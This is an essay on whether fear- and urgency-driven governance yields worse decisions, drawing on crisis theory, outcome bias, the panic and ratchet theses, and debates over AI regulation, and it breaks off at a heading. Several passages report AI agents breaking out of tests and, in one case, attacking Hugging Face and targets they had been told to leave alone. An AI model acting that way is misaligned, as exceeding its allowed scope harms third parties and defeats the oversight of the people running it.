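# Does Governance Driven by Fear and Urgency Produce Worse Decisions?

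## What the claim says and what counts as a worse decision

Governments make some of their largest decisions when officials are frightened, short of time or both. Wars, emergency laws, epidemic controls and, more recently, rules for artificial intelligence often begin this way. Critics have long argued that fear and haste spoil such decisions because alarmed officials consider too few options, choose the most readily available measure and do more than the danger calls for. This causal claim implies that the same government, facing the same danger with the same information, would have chosen better if it had been calmer or slower.

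AI has made the claim topical again, after a year in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked real computer systems. In September, Lind (2026) argued in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, can handle the dangers. One of the subheadings was "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". Parekh (2026), by contrast, complained that month in *AI*, a newsletter post, that governments were debating, drafting and waiting while the technology advanced faster than they acted. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of "a dangerous tipping point" and called on nations to act together urgently, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

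### Fear, messages, urgency, deadlines and emergencies

"Governing by fear and urgency" runs together several things that can occur apart.

Fear is a state of the people making a decision, and is different from a frightening message, which even a calm official can say or publish for effect. Presenting an issue mainly as a danger to be averted is called threat framing. The commentator Sharp (2026) made this distinction between fear and message in *Some of All Fears* when he called anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of public conversation about it irresponsible.

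Urgency is the belief that a decision must come soon, whereas a deadline is a fact about the situation. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials reasoned that once the Soviet missiles in Cuba were operational, trying to remove them would risk some being launched. If the officials were right, they had a real deadline. The political scientist Hermann observes in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* that most situations change after a measurable period whether or not officials notice. So people can feel hurried when they could decide just as well a month later, or feel no hurry and miss the last chance to act usefully.

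A legal emergency, finally, is a change in what the law allows a government to do. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, argues that executives in liberal democracies now seldom respond to a threat by setting the law aside. Their exceptional measures are usually new laws or powers that would be unacceptable without the threat, or existing emergency powers and procedures applied to a new kind of problem. Burnham's statement was urgent in tone, but it announced a Cabinet committee, a diplomatic campaign and an amendment to a cyber security bill, none of which is a legal emergency.

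The separation matters because evidence about one of these things is only weak evidence about the others. An experiment that frightens volunteers measures the effects of felt fear, usually without a deadline. A history of anti-terrorism laws records what legislatures did, and some of the legislators may have been calculating rather than afraid. If emergency powers linger for decades, that is a serious finding about law, but it doesn't show whether frightened people think badly.

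### Crisis and securitization

In everyday speech, a crisis is any serious problem. In the late 1960s, Hermann complained that this loose usage was one reason studies of crises had not built up a body of knowledge. Hermann proposed defining a crisis as a situation that threatens the decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time to respond before the situation changes, and takes them by surprise.

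All three conditions must hold. In June 1961 the Soviet Union threatened to sign a separate peace with East Germany within six months unless the Western powers withdrew their forces from Berlin. American officials found this very threatening, but Soviet leaders had made a similar demand in 1958, and six months is a fair amount of time, so the ultimatum doesn't qualify. The North Korean attack on South Korea in June 1950 meets all three conditions. President Truman first met his advisers about it on a Sunday evening and committed American ground forces early that Friday.

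Each condition is a matter of degree and has both a felt and a measurable side. Surprise, for example, can be judged from what officials report in interviews and memoirs, and from how often similar events have happened before and whether a contingency plan exists. Hermann arranges the three conditions as the edges of a cube whose corners are eight types of situation, one of which is crisis. If officials have a long time to decide instead of a short one, he calls the situation innovative, because the threat drives a search for new ideas. If time is short but officials expected the event, he calls it reflexive, because they carry out a plan they already have.

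By this definition, much of the argument about AI is not about a crisis. People have debated the dangers for years, so most of the surprise is gone, and they disagree mainly about how much time is left. A particular incident can still be a crisis.

A second concept, securitization, describes what happens when a frightening message succeeds. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of the "Copenhagen School" of security studies, set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker makes a securitizing move by presenting something as an existential threat, meaning a threat to the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect. Securitization occurs when the relevant audience accepts that the threat exists and that it justifies extraordinary measures. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, applies this to American warnings about Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware.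 The warnings are a securitizing move, and their success depends on European firms, officials and voters, many of whom have commercial reasons to doubt them.

Floyd shows that the 1998 book is inconsistent. One passage treats emergency action as a necessary component, while another requires only that someone argue that an existential threat exists. Floyd would drop the audience from the theory and ask whether the speaker, or someone acting on the speaker's instructions, changed behaviour and justified the change by the threat. That is easier to observe, but the audience is worth keeping because in a democracy a speaker usually has to persuade someone before the rules are relaxed.

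The word also implies disapproval. The Copenhagen School regarded security as "a negative", a failure of normal politics, according to an overview in E-International Relations. Saying that a government "securitized" migration or AI establishes only how it won consent, but readers may take it as proof of a bad decision.

### Good decisions and good results

A decision can be worse in its process or its outcome. Process quality depends on which options people considered, what information they sought, and whether they examined the risks. Outcome quality is how well things turned out, which also depends on luck. A driver who runs a red light and arrives safely has made a poor decision with a good outcome.

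People readily accept that a decision's quality is separate from its outcome, but they find it hard to judge decisions that way. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate the quality of the thinking behind several medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but he had an 8% chance of dying in surgery. His physician went ahead with the operation. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

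The students knew about the 8% risk in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the physician's reasoning from the death. Across all the matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. They rated it higher in 44% of pairs and lower in 9%. This is outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result even when the result adds no information about the decision.

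Twenty students is a very small sample, but the effect has held up in a larger one. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version of a case. They rated a decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when it succeeded than when it failed, which is a large difference for psychology. The difference was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who had said that outcomes should not count.

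Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, complicates the study of fear in government because people learned most of what they believe about past emergencies along with how those emergencies ended. London Business School's *Zero-one decisions in crisis* reports some evidence, without giving figures, that this bias is stronger in crises. It adds that people who expect others to judge them by results avoid taking risks, including sensible ones.

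Outcomes are still useful, and Baron and Hershey allow them as indirect evidence in two situations. The first is when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, so a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. This applies often in security policy, where outsiders rarely see the intelligence. The second is a run of similar decisions, because the judge can learn something about the odds from the results. Ten needless evacuations in a row suggest much more strongly than one that the officials ordering them have misjudged the danger.

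### Overreaction and underreaction

A government facing a possible danger can go wrong by acting or by failing to act.

| | The threat is real | The threat is false |
|---|---|---|
| The government acts | It averts or reduces the harm, if the measure works | False alarm: it pays for protection it did not need |
| The government does not act | Miss: the harm arrives unopposed | It saves the cost of the measure |

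The table sorts cases by how things turned out, but officials have to choose before they know. This report therefore uses "overreaction" and "underreaction" to mean doing more or less than the danger warranted on the evidence available at the time, so a false alarm is not necessarily an overreaction.

A correct decision can look wrong afterward. Suppose a measure costs 10 units and would completely prevent a harm of 100. The government should act if the chance of the harm is above 10%. At 20%, it would spend 10 to avoid an expected loss of 20, but in four cases out of five the harm would not have happened anyway and the measure will look like panic. If the chance is only 5%, the government should hold back, but in one case out of twenty the harm will happen and it will look negligent.

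Hindsight can also mislead because a measure that completely prevents a harm looks like a response to a false alarm. In both cases, the public sees an expensive measure and no harm. Anyone who counts past overreactions has to explain how they told the two apart.

### What a month of deliberation is worth

Often everyone agrees that something must be done, and the question is whether to choose a measure now or deliberate longer. Suppose a government has a favoured measure. If it chooses today, it has a 40% chance of picking the wrong one. A month of hearings and expert advice would lower that chance to 20%. A wrong measure does 50 units of harm, assuming money, lives and lost freedoms can be measured on one scale.

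The expected loss is 0.40 × 50 = 20 units if the choice is made today and 0.20 × 50 = 10 units if it is made in a month. Deliberation therefore reduces the expected loss by 10 units, so waiting is better only if the month's delay itself causes a loss of less than 10 units.

The expected harm from delay depends partly on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and a measure already in force would prevent it. If the disaster has a 0.5% chance of striking during the month, the expected harm from delay is 5 units and the government should wait. If the chance is 2%, the expected harm is 20 units and the government should act at once.

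Fear could distort each of these numbers, and in either direction.

Fear may lead a minister to misjudge the 40% chance that the first plausible measure is wrong. A frightened minister who badly wants the problem to be over may grow confident in that measure and put the chance at 25%, which makes deliberation seem worth only 2.5 units. Another minister, equally frightened, may come to distrust every option, put the chance at 60% and order a study.

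Fear can change the 20% itself as well as people's estimate of it. If alarm narrows the discussion, a month of meetings may reduce the chance of error only to 35%, so the month helps very little. But a serious threat can also put the ablest people to work on a problem and make them search harder, as Hermann expected when time allows. If they reduce the chance of error to 10%, the month is worth 15 units.

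The 50 units can shrink when officials dread the danger so much that they don't consider what the remedy might do. They can also grow, because officials fear blame for a failed measure as well as for a disaster. Which fear is stronger probably depends on whether acting or waiting would be easier to defend at an inquiry.

Someone who responds to the 1,000 and forgets the 0.5% will find any delay intolerable, while someone who finds the subject too unpleasant to think about may treat delay as harmless.

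A distortion does harm only when it moves the estimated cost of delay across the break-even point. Suppose the true cost is 6 units. A fearful government that doubles the figure to 12 will act at once and lose 4 units on average. If the true cost were 4, doubling it would not change the decision. Now suppose the true cost is 15 and a calm government estimates it at 6. It will wait and lose 5 units on average. Alarm that pushed its estimate past the break-even point would improve the decision. Critics of fear must therefore show both that it distorts judgement and that the calm estimate was about right to begin with. They and the defenders of alarm disagree on the second point.

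The example also leaves out a third option, which is to take a temporary measure and keep thinking. When Soviet forces began to stop traffic to West Berlin on 24 June 1948, the American general Lucius Clay called for an airlift to begin the next day as an interim measure. The president and his advisers did not agree to continue it on a larger scale until a month later. In the example, suppose that a month's delay would lose 15 units, and that a stopgap would use 2 units but prevent 9 units of that loss. Waiting would then lose 8 units in total, so it would be worthwhile again.

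### Why crises are hard to compare with calm periods

Comparing decisions made in crises with those made in quiet times is not a fair test of the claim, because crises bring harder problems as well as more fear. London Business School describes crises as combining novel problems with uncertainty, emotion and time pressure. In the same way, the higher death rate in intensive care than on ordinary wards doesn't show that intensive-care doctors are incompetent.

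Comparing frightened governments with calm ones can be badly misleading when they face different problems. Suppose calm governments choose well 80% of the time on familiar problems and 50% of the time on new ones, while frightened governments face only new problems and choose well 55% of the time. Fear has then helped slightly, by raising the success rate on new problems from 50% to 55%. But if we compared that 55% with the calm governments' 80% on familiar problems, fear would appear to ruin a quarter of decisions.

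The sample of crises also leans towards cases where the government had no plan. Hermann's definition of a crisis includes surprise, and planning reduces surprise, so dangers a government had prepared for tend not to count as crises.

A partial remedy is to use Hermann's cube to compare situations that differ on only one dimension. The Korean attack and the Berlin blockade both posed a severe threat and left little time to respond, but American officials had seen the blockade coming. Britain's announcement in February 1947 that it would stop its financial aid to Greece from April was also a surprise and a severe threat, but it left them weeks to respond instead of days, and the work that followed culminated in the Marshall Plan for European recovery. Such pairs help to isolate the effects of surprise and time. They help less with fear, which is not one of the cube's three dimensions, because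 two presidents can face an equal threat and be unequally afraid. Hermann proposed, as a hypothesis for later research, that crisis decisions tend more towards under- or overreaction than other decisions do. He also warned that case histories by different authors are poor material for testing it, since each author leaves out different things.

Later researchers tried to score process and outcome separately. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) examined presidential decisions in 19 crises for seven symptoms of defective procedure. *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) objected to that study's criteria and sources, using the Cuban missile crisis as a test case. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) covered 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. Schafer and Crichlow coded the process from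 case studies, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. Features of the situation mattered very little, either for the outcomes or for how well the group handled information. That is some evidence, at least within foreign policy, against the idea that harder problems alone explain both poor process and bad outcomes.

Even this design does not entirely escape outcome bias, because people who write case studies usually know the outcome. A historian explaining a disaster looks for options that the president ignored, and a historian explaining a success has less reason to. Whoever codes the decision process from their books is therefore likely to find more neglected options in the disasters.

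## The view that fear and haste distort policy

American civil libertarians have pressed this view for decades. In a 1987 speech in Jerusalem, the Supreme Court justice William Brennan said that after each security crisis the United States had realised, with remorse, that it had not needed to curtail civil liberties, but had then repeated the mistake in the next crisis.

The view that fear and haste distort policy rests on two claims. The panic thesis is that fear during an emergency leads people to support unwise and excessive policies. The ratchet thesis is that governments never fully give back the powers they gain in emergencies. In *Accommodating emergencies*, the law professors Adrian Vermeule and Eric Posner reject both, but they say that defenders of these claims must show that executive action is more likely to go wrong in emergencies than in normal times. A list of emergency blunders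 isn't enough, since governments also blunder in normal times.

### Judges in wartime

Court rulings partly solve the problem of comparing crises with calm periods, because the same court often rules on similar questions during an emergency and after it. Cole (2003) gives American examples in *Judging the Next Emergency*. More than a thousand people were convicted for speaking out against the First World War or the draft, and the Supreme Court overturned none of the convictions. During the Second World War, it upheld the internment of Japanese Americans. Yet soon after the Civil War it ruled that a president could not send a civilian to a military tribunal while the ordinary courts were open, and at the end of the Second World War it threw out a military tribunal's conviction of a civilian. Cole concludes that reasoned judgement is easier once passions have cooled.

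He gives several reasons why judges yield during a crisis. They identify with a government under attack, and they usually know less about the threat than the executive does. They worry that a president will ignore an adverse ruling, as Lincoln did in 1861. Above all, they dread being responsible for deaths. In a case about closed immigration hearings after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Judge Morton Greenberg told a civil liberties lawyer that the court could make a decision "and people could die". Greenberg had seen the second plane hit and could not forget it.

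Fear explains only part of this. In the internment case, the executive hid from the Supreme Court its own doubts about the threat, so even a calm court might have ruled the same way. The later judges also knew how each war had ended. Cole counts this hindsight as an advantage, but outcome bias could make a wartime measure look unnecessary to anyone who knows that the feared sabotage never came.

Emergency measures can also be excessive without anyone panicking. As Cole notes, they typically fall on noncitizens and others with little political voice. Most voters then gain whatever security the measures bring while a small group bears the burden, so even a calm majority could support them.

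Elections may make the distortion worse. The law professor Bruce Ackerman, in an argument published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, expects politicians to exploit panic by calling their rivals soft on terrorism, so that "the cycle of repression moves relentlessly forward". He trusts judges less than Cole does, and wants an "emergency constitution" that would allow effective measures for a short time.

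### How a small risk comes to look large

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described probability neglect, a more specific mechanism than "panic," in which people react to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is.

Suppose two dangers would each do 1,000 units of harm. One has a 2% chance of happening and the other a 0.02% chance, so the expected losses are 20 units and 0.2 units. A measure that costs 5 units and fully prevents the harm is worth adopting against the likelier danger, but against the other it costs 25 times the expected loss it prevents. Someone who considers only how bad the disaster would be, and ignores how likely it is, will adopt the measure in both cases.

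Probability neglect is easiest to diagnose when the odds are known, but much of the disagreement about AI is over the odds themselves. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, reports that experts put the chance of a superintelligence exterminating and replacing humanity anywhere from 1% to 50%. A person who believes the chance is 10% and acts on that belief is not neglecting probability, even if the critics who accuse them of it are right that the true figure is far below 1%.

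Beliefs about probability also spread from person to person. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a society can come to overestimate a risk through a process they call an availability cascade. It starts with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. After a striking event, such as a chemical leak, examples come to mind easily and people talk about them. Listeners who know little about the subject take the talk as evidence (an informational cascade), while others who have doubts keep quiet or join in to win approval and avoid censure (a reputational cascade). Both add to the talk, which brings examples to mind more easily and makes the risk seem more likely, so people talk about it even more.

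An informational cascade can start from very little evidence. Suppose residents think a local chemical is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time, and they speak in turn. The first two both have the hunch that it is dangerous, and say so. A third resident, whose own hunch is that it is safe, should still put the chance of danger at 70%, because two hunches outweigh one, and so agrees aloud. The fourth knows that the third would have agreed whatever their own hunch, so the fourth learns nothing from it and is in the same position as the third. If the chemical is harmless, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two hunches are both wrong, and a hundred people may then agree that it is dangerous because of those two mistakes.

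Kuran and Sunstein stress that joining an informational cascade is rational for someone with little information of their own. People can therefore join one without being frightened or reasoning badly. The theory supports the claim that public alarm misleads governments, but it does not show that fear makes people think badly.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades availability entrepreneurs, and find them in government, the media, charities and business. Companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise a few enormous damages awards, while environmental groups publicise disasters such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a buried chemical dump. Kuran and Sunstein treat the response to Love Canal as a costly error, along with the scares over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, and over the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996. They would protect civil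 servants from sudden public demands, require cost-benefit analysis and expert review, and put reliable information about risks on a public website.

They also say that such campaigns often do good by "overcoming public torpor", and include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. The same process can amplify a true warning or a false one, so a critic who finds a cascade still needs independent evidence that the danger is small. Some of the theory's admirers leave out this qualification. In *Availability Cascades*, the technology investor Marc Andreessen calls the theory the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. He introduces the theory with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten the public with hobgoblins, "most of them imaginary".

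### Why hasty measures last

Haste matters much more when governments are slow to repeal their mistakes, as the economist Robert Higgs argues they are. In the Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking*, he observes that Congress and presidents have adopted many of their most important policies in great haste during brief emergencies. Formal changes to institutions tend to become entrenched even when officials made them quickly, and some "temporary" measures have permanently enlarged the American government.

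A new agency is hard to abolish because it soon has a budget, as well as staff and clients who would lose if it closed. The people who would gain are scattered and may hardly notice. A politician who repeals a safeguard also risks blame for the next disaster, and gets little credit if nothing happens.

Entrenchment can make waiting better than acting at once. In the earlier example, a month's deliberation was worth 10 units, so a government that stood to lose 20 by waiting was right to act immediately. But if a wrong measure stays in force long enough to do 150 units of harm instead of 50, the month is worth 30 units and the government should wait. This holds only if the hasty measure would last that long. An expiry date that legislators respected would reduce the harm.

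Higgs is mainly concerned with the size and scope of government, including its role in the economy, whereas civil libertarians are concerned with the executive's power over individuals. One can grow without the other. Even by Cole's account, government power does not always ratchet upward after an emergency. Court rulings made after past emergencies now protect speech that advocates breaking the law, forbid guilt by association and subject racial discrimination to exacting scrutiny. These rulings limited what the government could do after September 2001.

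### From technopanics to AI

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, developed a similar argument about technology. In *How Fear Affects Policy*, the economist Lynne Kiesling describes his idea of a "technopanic", a moral panic (public outrage far out of proportion to the harm) over a particular new technology. Technopanics are fuelled by threat inflation, which is rhetoric that exaggerates what the technology could do to children, society or the economy. Thierer's original cases were online child safety, violent media, privacy and cybersecurity. He blames technopanics on nostalgia, special interests and the appeal of bad news, among other causes. He argues that they usually lead to censorship or regulation in advance of any harm. He would prefer people to learn to cope through education, labelling, experiment and changing social norms.

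Kiesling adds the case of digital electricity meters. California and Maine let customers refuse them because of scientifically unsupported claims that the meters' radio signals made people ill. This is a clear example of policy following a baseless fear, though a mild one, since an opt-out is much less restrictive than a ban.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, apply this view to AI. They trace the panic to February 2023, when the *New York Times* published a columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Open letters about extinction followed that spring, and in June *Time* ran a cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". They worry that such language "can motivate policymakers to propose and adopt stringent rules" that stop useful inventions. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics are levelheaded.

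They also list signs of a technopanic in writing: quasi-religious language, allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and failure to mention the costs of those controls. Their starkest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called for an end to all large AI training runs and a willingness to bomb data centres that break the ban. Failure to mention costs is a fault in any argument, but the other signs are poor evidence of error, because someone who correctly foresaw a catastrophe would probably demand sweeping controls too. Whether a threat has been inflated depends on how large it really is, which can't be judged from the style of the writing.

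In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, James Lewis calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics, all of them wrong. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Lewis warns that "exaggerated fear can lead to bad policy". He worries that rules based on such fear will stifle economies and hurt the less well-off most, and he gives fear of mass unemployment as his best example.

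Lewis's list is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose warnings that failed. He also doesn't separate baseless warnings from those that people heeded, such as the warnings of famines that plant breeders worked hard to prevent. One of his other examples is doubtful. He compares a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with a count of 7 million deaths from Covid-19, but the World Health Organization has estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Lewis also says the existential threat from AI has no basis in fact, which is now harder to say of every step in that scenario. The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, also thinks science-fiction scenarios are "primarily a vessel for fear" and no guide to realistic policy, but he accepts that AI systems are already hacking their way out of containment.

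Lind wrote in September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies had called for regulation. He prefers existing law largely because he sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. A single comprehensive AI law or industry-written code would, in his view, treat these uses as one thing. Lind cites two unlikely allies, President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Both said that month that existing law already covers dangerous AI, but Khan only partly supports his position, since she also favoured new efforts alongside enforcement.

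The point about definitions is good, and haste makes it more pressing, because a hurried legislature is unlikely to define AI clearly. The argument is weaker on harm that occurs before a system has any particular use. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No hospital or banking regulator was responsible for that test. General laws on hacking and negligence still apply, but mostly after the damage is done.

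### Resilience when nobody knows

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case against drastic measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, each with its own pace.

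Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they may be wrong, and their advice is meant to allow for it. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, and to prepare for catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Drastic interventions are based on the assumption that superintelligent AI would be very hard to control. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, those interventions will make matters much worse, because the dangers will be familiar ones such as inequality. For instance, a rule that let only a few companies build advanced AI would concentrate its profits and power.

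This argument depends on how likely AI is to prove uncontrollable and how much society would lose if it did. Suppose, using invented figures, that society loses 30 units under drastic restrictions, whatever AI turns out to be. Under a policy of resilience, it loses 5 units if AI is normal and 100 if AI proves uncontrollable. Resilience then has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of uncontrollable AI is below about 26%. If the loss from uncontrollable AI were 1,000 units instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 2.5%.

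Preferring resilience is therefore justified only if the probability of losing control is low or if there is confidence that resilience would limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities and say they are describing the median outcome, but unlikely outcomes matter at least as much for this decision. They wrote in April 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents went after targets they had been instructed to leave alone. That attack is a reason to raise the estimated probability of losing control somewhat. Their advice to reduce uncertainty still holds, because better information is valuable whichever side of the threshold one starts on.

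### Alarm as a business strategy

Other critics think that fear of AI has served the companies that build it. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that scrutinises automated decisions, compares these companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new tactic of drawing attention to enormous future dangers, so that present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the makers of AI seem competent to control it.

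His main evidence is a sequence of events. A 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium, but none of them observed one. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject.

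This is suggestive, but the order of events doesn't show that talk of extinction caused the retreat. Lobbying over costs and competitiveness alone could have caused it. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives agreed on the strategy in secret. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe an inverted moral panic. In the classic pattern, newspapers exaggerate a small incident, public figures condemn a marginal group, and the authorities introduce controls that outlast the panic. With AI, they argue, the chief executives and investors who sell the technology raise the loudest alarm. Telling the public that a product could end civilisation advertises its power and helps to justify investment, as well as licensing schemes that small competitors cannot afford. Meanwhile, questions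 about energy, water, surveillance and labour go unanswered.

They probably overstate how far the alarm comes from industry. For examples of extreme rhetoric, Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors quote the heads of non-profit institutes, academics and newspaper columnists. Companies may profit from a fear they did not create. If so, their motives are weak evidence of whether the fear is justified.

### Less regulation, or a different kind

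These critics agree that alarm distorts policy but disagree about whether it leads to too much restriction or too little. Thierer and his co-authors worry that rules will go too far, and Lewis finds the existing norms for responsible AI unnecessary at best. Kayser-Bril thinks alarm helped companies escape rules that Europe needed. Both complaints could be true if governments regulated distant dangers too heavily and present harms too lightly.

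The two camps sometimes agree on remedies. Luccioni and LaCroix, like Lind, say that "AI" covers too many different things for a single law and want to reuse existing rules. They want regulators to treat the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary failure of corporate responsibility and cybersecurity, not as the unpredictable behaviour of a machine. But they also want companies to answer for harms to workers, artists and the environment, which would require much more intervention than Thierer would accept.

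Many of these writers have something at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Thierer worked at the R Street Institute and Taylor Barkley at the Abundance Institute when the technopanic primer appeared. Both institutes generally favour light regulation, as does the Mercatus Center, which published Higgs's essay and Thierer's first paper on technopanics. AlgorithmWatch campaigns for stronger oversight. Butterick represents plaintiffs in eight copyright suits against AI companies, and Cole was a lawyer in some of the cases he discusses. Their arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to prefer evidence selected by other people.

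### What the view predicts

The view makes several predictions that evidence could contradict.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Frightened or hurried people consider fewer options and seek less information than they would on the same problem if calm. | Fear or a deadline leaves their search unchanged, or widens it. |
| Support for a measure depends more on how vivid a danger is than on how likely it is. | Support follows the best available estimates of the risk. |
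| Alarmed governments overreact more often than they underreact. | Underreaction is at least as common, or alarm mainly corrects it. |
| Emergency measures outlast their purpose by more than ordinary laws do. | Legislatures and courts cut back emergency powers as readily as ordinary ones. |

Most laws remain in force for a long time, so it is important to compare emergency powers with ordinary laws. An emergency power that lasts 30 years supports the ratchet thesis only if a similar law passed in a calm period would probably have ended sooner.

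If Thierer and his co-authors are right, waves of alarm about AI should lead to strict, binding rules that block useful products. If Kayser-Bril is right, they should lead to voluntary promises about future dangers and weaker rules on present harms. If alarm grew and governments passed few rules of any kind, that would be evidence against the first prediction. Evidence against the second would be a period in which rules on present and future harms grew together.

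## The view that alarm is needed to act in time

Calm governments make bad decisions too, and a common one is to leave a danger alone. Before September 2001, American airline security assumed that hijackers were unwilling to die and unable to fly the aircraft. The attacks disproved both assumptions. Posner and Vermeule (2004) point out in *Emergencies and Political Change* that the attacks also raised the estimated value of better security from hundreds of lives saved to thousands, and from millions of dollars to billions. Much of the support for tighter rules may therefore have come from new information, although an observer who noticed only the fear could mistake that support for panic.

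### Two views of fear

Posner and Vermeule had written *Accommodating Emergencies* a year earlier to defend the way American courts usually behave in wartime. Under what they call the accommodation view, constitutional limits should loosen in an emergency. Power moves from the states to the federal government, and from Congress and the courts to the executive. Supporters of strict enforcement, the opposing view, would keep the same rules at all times. They point out that the rules already allow for danger, since a court looking for a "compelling interest" behind a government action will find one more easily after an attack. In practice, the two sides disagree about how far judges should defer to the executive.

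Posner and Vermeule think fear is just as likely to make people attend to dangers they had ignored, and to motivate them to act, as it is to make them exaggerate a threat. Supporters of strict enforcement usually assume that it leads to exaggeration. Posner and Vermeule don't count cases to show that the two effects are equally common, so their claim is better read as a challenge to that assumption than as a finding. Some political psychology supports them. According to *How Fear and Anger Impact Democracy*, published by the Social Science Research Council, habit serves people well in familiar surroundings, but in unfamiliar ones fear makes them rely on it less and consider other courses of action. Critics of fear expect it to make people consider fewer options.

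"People ought to be afraid" can mean several things. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, a philosophical article on Greta Thunberg's demand that people panic about climate change, separates the claim that panic fits the danger from the claim that panic will reliably produce quick and effective action. Defenders of alarm need both claims to be true, but either can be true without the other. A well-founded fear can paralyse people, for example, and a groundless one can lead them to build a useful flood wall.

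People who hold this view also need a definition of rationality that allows for emotion. In a study of three anti-terrorism laws, Vermeule (2008) defines a rational legislature as one that updates its estimate of a risk as the evidence warrants, and delegates power to the executive accordingly. By that definition, a legislature's rationality depends on how it responds to evidence, whether it is frightened or calm.

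### Ratchets and restraints

Posner and Vermeule object to the ratchet thesis, arguing that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets constitutional powers rise but stops them from falling. They also find it odd that citizens would keep consenting to emergency powers if those powers reliably became permanent. They accept that presidents have grown more powerful, but think long-term changes in technology and population explain this better than a series of emergencies does. Individual rights have also expanded over the same period, which a ratchet against liberty should have prevented.

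The objection is only partly right. Higgs's account of why hasty measures last works well for agencies and ordinary laws, but less well for constitutional doctrine, which has no staff or clients to defend it. Judges have also tightened the limits on government after past emergencies, as Cole himself records. So Posner and Vermeule are probably right about constitutional law, but wrong if they also mean statutes and budgets. Their point about consent is even weaker. Voters in the weeks after an attack may care very little about the law in 20 years, and many of the people who will live under it are too young to vote.

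Posner and Vermeule also doubt that law can cure a panic. They argue that expecting frightened people to follow restraining rules assumes those people can set aside their fear. They report little evidence that constitutions or other institutions can calm people down or make them choose the laws they would have chosen when calm.

Cole's evidence casts doubt on the idea that the restraint can come from someone else, such as a judge with a secure job. Judge Greenberg, in the case about immigration hearings, had a secure job but was plainly afraid, and the justices who upheld internment may have been afraid too. Courts seem to restrain governments best some years after an emergency, when their rulings can still shape the response to the next one but come too late for most of the people already harmed.

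### Panic about government power

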